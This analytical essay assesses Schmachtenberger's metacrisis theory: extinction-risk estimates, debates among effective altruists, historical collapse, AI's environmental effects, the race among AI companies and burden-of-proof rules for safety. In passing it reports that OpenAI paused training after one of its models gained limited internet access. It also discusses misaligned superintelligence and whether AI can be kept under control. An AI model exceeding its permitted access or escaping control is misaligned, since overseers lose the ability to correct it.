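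Later estimates are lower but also rank AI as the most likely cause of extinction. In a forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023, specialists put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the chance of extinction from AI at 3 per cent. Forecasters with strong records on other questions put these at 1 per cent and 0.38 per cent. But those forecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, at 4 per cent compared with about 2 per cent. Ord said in 2024 that the risk from climate change had fallen since his book and that the risk from nuclear war had risen.

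The low rank of ecological damage is open to dispute for a similar reason. A ruined harvest or a lost coastline can kill millions without threatening the species, so it counts for little in a table of extinction risks. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that scientists have studied the worst climate scenarios too little to dismiss them. Environmental damage may also do much of its harm indirectly, by making states poorer and more likely to fight.

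### The debate among effective altruists

Effective altruists try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and many work on existential risk. In January 2023 a member of their online forum asked why they paid so little attention to Schmachtenberger. A former particle physicist who posts as EuanMcLean gave the fullest answer in 2025, in a dialogue between two AI safety researchers.

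One of them, Diego, worries that a technique for making AI safe won't matter if the next company doesn't use it. Even if every company did, other dangerous inventions would follow, and people would have to suppress them one by one. He blames a culture in which people take rivalry for human nature, assume that new technology is good and trust markets to solve problems. Using the movement's usual three tests, he gives the metacrisis 10 out of 10 for scale, 9 for neglectedness and 2 for tractability, meaning how much difference extra work would make.

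His colleague Amina answers that there isn't time, because she expects AI to transform the world within a couple of years. She compares this to a heart attack, when the patient needs a defibrillator before a low-fat diet. At least one reader agreed with her. Diego replies that AI may take longer, and that culture can change quickly, as teenage slang does. A critic called Thom objected that slang is not the deep layer of assumptions that Diego blames. Diego would do better to point to institutions, which can change faster than culture. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. But that treaty dealt with only one problem, so it is weak support for treating all the risks together.

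Another reader doubted that a single solution to five problems is as plausible as five specialised ones. If a reform has a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem, and the chances are independent, it has about a 3 per cent chance of solving all five. The best reply is that a general remedy can be worth having without solving everything. Nineteenth-century cities reduced cholera, typhoid and dysentery together by building sewers, without first finding the cause of all disease. Sewers did not prevent smallpox, which required a vaccine.

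Another complaint was that the word "metacrisis" treats every threat as equal, when some are far larger than others. Ord's estimates support this complaint, but they also provide the best defence of Schmachtenberger, because Ord separately considered conditions that make several risks worse. He guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk this century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. That is more than one and a half percentage points, or over ten times his estimate for nuclear war alone. Rivalry between great powers is therefore a serious candidate for treatment on Ord's figures, although AI still ranks higher.

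One reader said that her friends already held most of these views, but called themselves anarchists and blamed capitalism. Schmachtenberger's diagnosis is broader than theirs. The Soviet Union abolished most private business, yet it ran one side of the nuclear arms race and drained much of the Aral Sea to grow cotton. Schmachtenberger told Rutt that he was not proposing Marxism either. His model was the human body, which stores calcium in the bones for whichever organ needs it. But if capitalist and communist states both had open-loop economies, nobody has yet seen a large society without one.

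### Repeated draws

Diego's best argument is that even a small risk of catastrophe, taken enough times, will eventually end in one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. His hypothesis is that the urn contains a black ball, and that a world with weak policing, no effective global government and people with many different motives would not survive drawing it.

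If each draw has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, the chance of surviving *n* draws is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. At 1 per cent a draw, the chance of surviving 69 draws is just under half. But if the risk started at 10 per cent and people learned enough from each draw to halve the risk of the next, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Dealing with dangers one at a time can therefore work, so long as each remedy makes the next danger easier to handle. Inspectors, treaties and safety engineers might achieve that without changing the underlying culture.

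Bostrom's hypothesis also points to a different treatment from Schmachtenberger's. Bostrom looked most closely at very effective policing, possibly with constant surveillance, and at stronger global government. Schmachtenberger told Rutt that a surveillance state would collapse too, because tight control would keep it from innovating fast enough as conditions changed.

### Did earlier civilisations destroy themselves?

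Schmachtenberger supports his forecast with history. He first told Rutt that most earlier civilisations had decayed from within and collapsed, and later said that all of them had failed. *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* lists Easter Island, the Maya and Mesopotamia as cases he uses.

Archaeologists have largely abandoned the story, popularised by Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005), that Easter Islanders felled their trees and then starved and fought until few were left. The trees did disappear, but when J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (2024) studied the genomes of 15 islanders, they found no sign of a population crash before Europeans arrived. The population grew until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raids and disease nearly wiped the islanders out.

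The Maya abandoned many of their great southern cities between about 750 and 950, after long droughts and wars, but cities further north, such as Chichén Itzá, grew in the same period, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today. Mesopotamia fits Schmachtenberger's argument best. Thorkild Jacobsen and Robert Adams argued in 1958 that irrigation had left salt in the southern fields until wheat would no longer grow, which is an open loop in his sense. Later scholars have disputed how much harm the salt did, and scribes in the region kept writing cuneiform for well over a thousand years after the supposed ruin.

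In all these places, people survived the political order they lived under. *Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, argues that this is the normal pattern. Readers on the Forum likewise argued that what fell in Diego's examples, which included the Romans and the Ottomans, was a state or a dynasty. Schmachtenberger's talk of life cycles has some support when applied to states. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) examined hundreds of premodern states and found that their risk of ending rose steeply over the first two centuries and then levelled off.

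Thom also argued that if every culture collapses, changing the culture won't help, and if culture decides the outcome, the fate of very different cultures is little guide to this one's. Schmachtenberger can answer that all those cultures had rivalry in common, but they also shared farming, rulers and bad harvests. To show that rivalry was to blame, he would need at least one large civilisation that did without it and lasted, and by his own account none has existed. His case therefore has to rest on the new global reach of weapons and pollution, and the historical record can't show how that will turn out.

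### What would count against the theory

If the theory is that an open-loop economy is sufficient to cause collapse, it needs a date by which collapse would happen, because any civilisation still standing can be said to be heading for collapse. The theory needs narrower definitions if it treats such an economy as a necessary cause of catastrophe, since someone can currently trace almost any disaster to people who wanted something and overlooked a side effect.

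The claim that rivalry contributes to many risks is easier to test, because if it is true, those risks should fall together when rivalry eases. The end of the Cold War was a rough test. The world's nuclear arsenals shrank from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 now, Russia admitted to the Soviet germ weapons programme and said it would end it, and governments agreed to ban chemical weapons. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 per cent since 1990. Of these risks, only those from weapons fell as rivalry between states eased, which suggests at least two problems that need separate treatments. Schmachtenberger could reply that economic rivalry replaced military rivalry, but he would then need a way to measure rivalry that doesn't depend on the damage it is supposed to explain.

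People who accept that the risks share a cause also disagree about what it is. *Metacrisis*, an overview by the same author as the essay on AI governance, traces the idea to a 2011 paper that blamed the way society organises innovation. *As requested by Robert*, a post on a forum for sympathisers, ranks eight root causes, with population growth first and culture last, whereas Diego thought culture was at the root of everything. *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* itself lists whether the framing is valid among the questions that still need research.

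EuanMcLean concedes that these ideas are hard to state explicitly, but doesn't think this makes them false. He reports that metacrisis thinkers compare effective altruists to a man who looks for his keys under the lamppost because the light is better there. In his reply to Thom, he argues that personal experience should count where studies have found nothing. Personal experience may well be a good reason to look into something, but it's a poor guide to whether a remedy is working. A donor or government would need to know whether the remedy works before putting it ahead of, say, safer laboratories.

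Thom asked how anyone could score the tractability of a problem that the people studying it had not yet defined. He also pointed out that movements that changed whole societies tended to pursue one demand at a time. British abolitionists won a ban on the slave trade in 1807, but Parliament did not vote to end slavery in most of the empire until 1833.

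## What the argument says about AI

In Schmachtenberger's theory, AI is a potential catastrophic risk alongside pandemics and war, because people may build a system with its own goals that nobody can stop. AI also makes the other risks worse, because the companies and states that cause them are using it. In a 2023 conversation with Nate Hagens, transcribed by organism.earth, Schmachtenberger said that AI in the service of today's goals "acts as an accelerant of them all".

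Schmachtenberger argues that developers train an AI system towards an objective that serves their employer, such as profit for a listed company or national security for an army. He considers such goals too narrow. In his view, a system that achieves them more effectively will do more damage to whatever they leave out, even if it works as its makers intended.

Here he differs from people whose main fear is a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans whose goals conflict with theirs. They want to know how to make such a system do what its makers want. Schmachtenberger takes that danger seriously, but solving it would not solve the problem he describes, because an obedient superintelligence owned by an oil company would still look for oil. He concludes that competing companies and states cannot safely build increasingly general AI, and that only a group whose goal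 was "the thriving of all life in perpetuity" might manage it. He doesn't explain what that goal means when living things have conflicting interests, as people and malaria parasites do, or how an outsider could tell whether a group really held it.

### A technology for every purpose

Military planners call a technology dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications. Schmachtenberger calls AI "omni-use". AI can help design drones, drugs, propaganda and the chips that run more AI, whereas a nuclear weapon doesn't help anyone design a drone. Whoever develops AI for one good purpose also makes it easier for everyone else to pursue their own purposes, good or bad.

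In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that AI used to find new drugs can also be used to design toxic molecules. Their company's software normally screened out toxicity. When they set it to seek toxicity instead, it proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. They made none of the molecules, and doing so would have required ingredients, equipment and skill.

Electricity and computers also improved almost every other technology, so AI is less unusual here than Schmachtenberger suggests. AI's ability to supply some of the skill needed for an attack is newer. He points out that people who want to kill at random have rarely been good engineers, which has protected everybody else. But omni-use alone doesn't determine whether attackers or defenders gain more, because a thief and a bank can use the same tool to find a hole in the bank's software.

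### Is the market already a superintelligence?

Schmachtenberger defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and uses that definition to compare markets with AI. Some people search for new ways to "turn the world into dollars", and others copy and refine whatever pays. Computer scientists would call the first activity search and the second optimisation. Nobody directs the market as a whole, yet it solves problems that no single person could. He calls it "a general autonomous superintelligence" that runs on human minds and serves the sum of people's narrow goals.

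The comparison also covers what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to seek the same means, such as energy and money. A firm that wants to cure cancer and a firm that wants to sell cigarettes both need capital. Schmachtenberger thinks this is how an economy accumulates power that nobody wanted for its own sake.

A few minutes later he said it was still an open question whether the market is a superintelligence. The AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy gave a reason to think it isn't on The Great Simplification (2025). He agreed that the economy can make semiconductors, which no individual can, but he defined superintelligence as something more capable than the economy. Markets also respond to outside control, which a misaligned superintelligence might not. If a government taxes carbon, firms that never cared about the climate start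 looking for ways to emit less. They may lobby against the tax, as Schmachtenberger would point out, but the market as a whole doesn't form a plan to defeat it.

### The mine that AI makes profitable

Schmachtenberger's main ecological example is a mineral deposit that costs slightly too much to exploit. AI interprets the seismic data better, so the company drills fewer useless holes. This makes the deposit profitable, and a mine replaces the ecosystem there.

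Suppose copper sells for $9,000 a tonne and a deposit would cost $10,000 a tonne to mine. AI cuts that cost by 15 per cent, to $8,500, so the company opens the mine and earns $500 a tonne. If the mine also does $2,000 of damage per tonne to a river and the people who use it, the full cost is $10,500 and society as a whole loses $1,500 on each tonne. If the company had to pay for the damage, it would not open the mine. But if AI cut the mining cost to $6,500, the mine would be worth opening even at its full cost of $8,500. The harm occurs because the company doesn't pay for the $2,000 of damage, and AI increases the number of places where this determines whether a mine opens.

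Schmachtenberger calls this a Jevons paradox, which understates his case. Cheaper mining doesn't save any copper for extra demand to use up, so any extra copper people buy is a net addition. How much extra they buy depends on the price. If the price falls by 10 per cent and buyers take 4 per cent more, extraction rises by 4 per cent, and some of the new mine's output only replaces output from older mines. Some of the copper will also go into power lines and electric cars, which replace oil.

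The acceleration also has limits. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found in 2021 that mines had taken an average of more than 16 years to go from discovery to production, and better maps shorten only part of that time. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a technology spreads only as fast as organisations, habits and laws change, and that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

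### AI's own footprint

Schmachtenberger said on The Great Simplification in 2024 that AI affects the environment in three ways, each broader than the last. The first is the energy, water and materials that AI itself uses, which he said "is not really the big topic". The second is its use in mining, oil and other extractive industries, and the third is the growth it brings to the whole economy.

The figures support him on that. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and that this would more than double by 2030. These figures include ordinary computing as well as AI. Schmachtenberger said that data centres used more energy than any country outside the top 16, including Italy and Australia, but this is true only of electricity, which is about a fifth of the energy people use.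 The IEA also estimated that data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, including the water used to generate their power. That is little more than 0.01 per cent of the fresh water people withdraw.

However, world averages hide local strain. Data centres already use about a quarter of the electricity in Virginia, one of Schmachtenberger's examples, and a few billion litres of water matter a great deal in a dry valley.

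Google's figures look like a rebound within this innermost circle. The company reported in 2025 that the energy needed for a typical text request to its Gemini assistant had fallen 33-fold in a year, yet its data centres used 27 per cent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. Efficiency per request is therefore a poor guide to total use. The figures don't prove that efficiency caused the increase, because the two periods only partly overlap and Google would have expanded anyway.

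### AI's effect on everything else

The IEA also estimated what existing AI tools could save if industries adopted them widely, for example by running factories and power grids more efficiently. The second-last row below shows that estimate, and the last row shows what would remain if rebound cancelled half of it.

| | Million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year |
|---|---|
| Data centres' electricity, 2024 | 180 |
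| Data centres' electricity, 2035 | 300 to 500 |
| Possible savings from AI, 2035 | 1,400 |
| The same savings after a 50% rebound | 700 |

On these numbers, AI would save more emissions than it produces. Nicholas Stern and colleagues (2025) gave a more hopeful estimate: AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in electricity, food and cars alone, while its own power use would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes. But both savings estimates describe what could happen, and the IEA warned that nothing yet ensures such wide adoption.

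Neither comparison includes the outermost circle. The IEA's possible saving equals about 5 per cent of the energy sector's emissions in 2035. If emissions rise in step with output, AI would cancel that saving by making the economy 5 per cent larger. If they rise half as fast, the economy would have to be 10 per cent larger. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would raise world output by 7 per cent over ten years, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expected only 1 or 2 per cent for the United States. Whether AI helps or harms the climate therefore depends mostly on how much growth it causes and how clean that growth is.

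Alexandra Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford similarly argued in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) that researchers count AI's direct footprint but neglect its effects on behaviour and markets, which are harder to measure. Neither they nor Schmachtenberger have quantified those effects. The Great Simplification's summary of its 2024 episode, *The Wide Boundary Impacts of AI with Daniel Schmachtenberger*, states without qualification that AI's current path leads towards ecological destruction, but no one has shown this.

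Some of Schmachtenberger's evidence is weak. He said that 92 per cent of oil companies had major contracts with AI companies, but the number seems to come from a survey by the accounting firm EY that counted firms investing in AI or only planning to. To show that AI will increase material use, he cited forecasts that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, would be worth $10 trillion and Tesla $25 trillion. Those figures are share values, which reflect investors' expectations of future profits and can rise without any increase in material use.

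Optimists reply that AI will loosen the limits. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that it would probably improve clean energy, carbon removal and laboratory-grown meat. Davis (2026) revisited that essay in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which borrows its title, and could no longer imagine the benefits outweighing the harms. Schmachtenberger accepts that AI might help with fusion or batteries, but he argued in 2024 that it had sped up work people already did well and had not yet made the fundamental breakthroughs. That description is now out of date, because AI has begun to solve problems that researchers had failed to solve for decades. His point about timing holds up better, because even with a working fusion design, the world would still have to build thousands of power stations.

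Very fast growth would make the optimists' case harder to defend. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce a plan for a deliberate slowdown of AI that would still mean "economic growth roughly doubling every year". If that means the economy doubles each year, material use per dollar would have to halve each year to keep total material use level.

Schmachtenberger proposes binding efficiency gains by law, so that every new megawatt of renewable power forces a megawatt of fossil power to close. Hagens objected that the world could not swap its whole energy supply this way without using less. A swap by megawatt would also cut the supply of electricity, because a solar farm produces about a fifth of what it would if the sun always shone, and a coal plant usually runs far more of the time. A swap by megawatt-hour would work better. A falling cap on emissions would have the same effect without matching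 each new plant to an old one, and extra demand from data centres would then raise the price of permits instead of emissions.

### Can the leaders of the race stop it?

Schmachtenberger said on The Great Simplification in 2024 that the people running AI companies all gave the same argument, which was that someone will build superintelligence, nobody can stop everyone from doing so, and the safest course is therefore to build it first. He called this the most intense motivated reasoning he had seen, and noted that each of them thought he himself should win. OpenAI's founders had started it out of fear of DeepMind, and others had left OpenAI over safety to start Anthropic, which then joined the race. He also argued that whoever leads an arms race can stop it, because only a likely winner can credibly offer the others a deal.

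The events of 2026 test both claims. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Amodei called for a slowdown the same month. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

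In November, Amodei set out his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies were trying to write rules in their own favour.

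AI company leaders who race while supporting a slowdown are behaving much as someone caught in a multipolar trap would. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and considers waiting 90 days between generations of its model. If it waits alone, it loses half its lead the first time and the rest the second. If all the companies wait, their relative positions don't change. It therefore makes sense to race while asking for a law against racing, and the leaders' support for a slowdown doesn't show that anyone has escaped the trap. That support does count against the idea that they will always insist the race can't be stopped.

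Sacks's explanation fits the same public statements, so choosing between the two explanations depends on the details of the rules. A compulsory wait hurts the leading company most, while expensive paperwork is hardest on small companies. The bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was less strict than Amodei's later plan. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web's October 2026 report on the leak.

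Short pauses by one company are weak evidence too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access. The pause shows that OpenAI can stop when its own system alarms it, but stopping for eleven days did little to weaken its position.

A company giving up a lead it could have kept would be better evidence of an escape, if it did so under a rule that also bound its Chinese competitors and that outsiders could check. The rule would then have to survive the first time a signatory thought it could win by cheating. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) discusses what such an agreement might contain, including chip tracking, limits on the size of training runs and inspections. Such an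 agreement is more practical than it sounds because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips. But developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips, so a limit on computing power would have to fall over time.

### Between catastrophe and control

Schmachtenberger worries about even a successful agreement, because someone has to enforce it. The race leads to catastrophe if many groups compete and none can control the rest. A single group that controls everybody can prevent catastrophe, but nobody can correct its mistakes or remove it when it becomes corrupt, an outcome he calls dystopia.

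AI makes a dystopia easier to run. At its height the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 90,000 people to watch a country of 16 million. Governments can already collect far more messages and pictures than their staff can examine, and Schmachtenberger points out that AI can examine them all. He also suggests that AI could replace markets by tracking every good and resource, which would revive central planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek's objection to planning would still apply in part, because planners lacked knowledge as well as computing power. People reveal some of that knowledge only when they decide what to buy at a given price, so sensors can't collect it if people never have to make those decisions.

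Schmachtenberger hopes for a "third attractor". In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system tends towards from many starting points. His would be a new way for large numbers of people to make decisions together, wiser than markets or present democracies and with checks on power. AI would support it as the printing press supported democracy. He doesn't specify who would vote on what, who would enforce the result against a nuclear power, or how the world would adopt such a system. He also hasn't shown that it would be an attractor, which people would drift back to after a crisis without having to defend it constantly.

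The nearest working examples are small. In 2015 Taiwan's government used Polis, software that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements, to find points of agreement about regulating Uber. Computers can help thousands of strangers find common ground, but in Taiwan officials still had to turn that agreement into law.

The dilemma may also be less stark than he makes it. Nuclear inspectors can check a country's reactors without governing it, and an authority could count chips without reading anyone's messages. His own proposal that the leading powers negotiate a verified agreement falls between his two bad outcomes and is far more concrete than the third attractor.

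### Proving safety first

In the meantime Schmachtenberger wants to reverse the burden of proof. If a technology might do irreversible and catastrophic harm, he thinks its developers should have to prove that it is safe before they proceed. "If we do not get that, I don't think we make it," he said in 2024. His example is leaded petrol, which companies sold for decades before governments banned it. He says Americans lost a billion IQ points because of it, and Michael McFarland and colleagues (2022) estimated the loss at 824 million. Doctors had warned of the danger in the 1920s, so an earlier demand for proof might well have prevented most of the harm.

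Regulators already work this way with new medicines, though they ask for good evidence rather than proof. OpenAI now writes safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and reviews each model before its own staff may use it and again before release, but it is judging its own work. The bill that leaked in October would have left the burden with the government, the reverse of what Schmachtenberger wants.

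Hagens asked who would enforce such a rule, since the AI companies would decide that the risk was worth taking. Schmachtenberger replied that the leaders of the race would have to bind themselves. His demand that developers prove safety also conflicts with his 2023 claim that no list of measurable quantities can capture everything that matters. A developer can prove safety only against a stated standard, and in his view every such standard leaves something out.

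The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. "A pause is not enough," he told The Great Simplification (2026), because nobody could keep a superintelligence under control for ever without a single slip. The Great Simplification's *Don't Build Gods*, the notes to that episode, raises the possibility that safe superintelligence is mathematically impossible. If it is, no developer could meet the burden of proof, and Schmachtenberger's rule would become a permanent ban. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, Forrest Landry, whose ideas Schmachtenberger draws on, said a proof would require knowing the AI's inputs, modelling its inner workings well enough to predict its behaviour, and comparing that behaviour with a definition of safety. Computer scientists have proved that no single method can do this for every possible program. But they have also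 proved important properties of particular programs designed to make such proofs possible, so the general result doesn't rule out a safe design.

Schmachtenberger was describing the same difficulty when he claimed on The Jim Rutt Show that safety analysis is "NP-hard" while invention is not. To make the claim precise, suppose an analyst has a list of facts about the world that could each be true or false, such as whether a rival copies the technology, and asks whether any combination of them leads to disaster. With 40 facts there are about a trillion combinations, and a computer checking a million a second would need 13 days to get through them. With 60 facts it would need more than 36,000 years. If a logical formula describes which combinations are harmful, this is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

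But invention can take the same form, because an inventor also searches for a combination of parts that works. The difference between the two tasks is this:

$$\text{invent: } \exists d\; W(d) \qquad\qquad \text{invent safely: } \exists d\;\forall c\;\big(W(d)\wedge S(d,c)\big)$$

Here *W(d)* means that design *d* works, and *S(d,c)* that it is safe in circumstances *c*. The inventor needs one design that works, while the careful inventor needs one that is also safe in all circumstances. Most computer scientists believe that problems of the second form are harder in general, though nobody has proved it. So Schmachtenberger is probably right that safety is the harder task, but NP-hardness is the wrong way to express the difference.

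Such results describe the worst case. Software that chip makers routinely use can solve satisfiability problems with millions of variables, because real problems have structure that a program can exploit. Missing knowledge is usually the greater obstacle. When chemists introduced CFCs as a refrigerant around 1930, no amount of computing would have revealed the danger to the ozone layer, because nobody worked out the relevant chemistry until 1974.

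Rutt objected on the same show that if nobody can foresee the effects of a technology, the advice amounts to never doing anything. Schmachtenberger gave his best answer four years later, when he told Hagens that developers use the impossibility of foreseeing everything as an excuse for not trying to foresee anything. That answer supports a more modest rule than requiring proof. Developers would have to look harder for harms that could be worse or more permanent, and release a technology in stages small enough to reverse.
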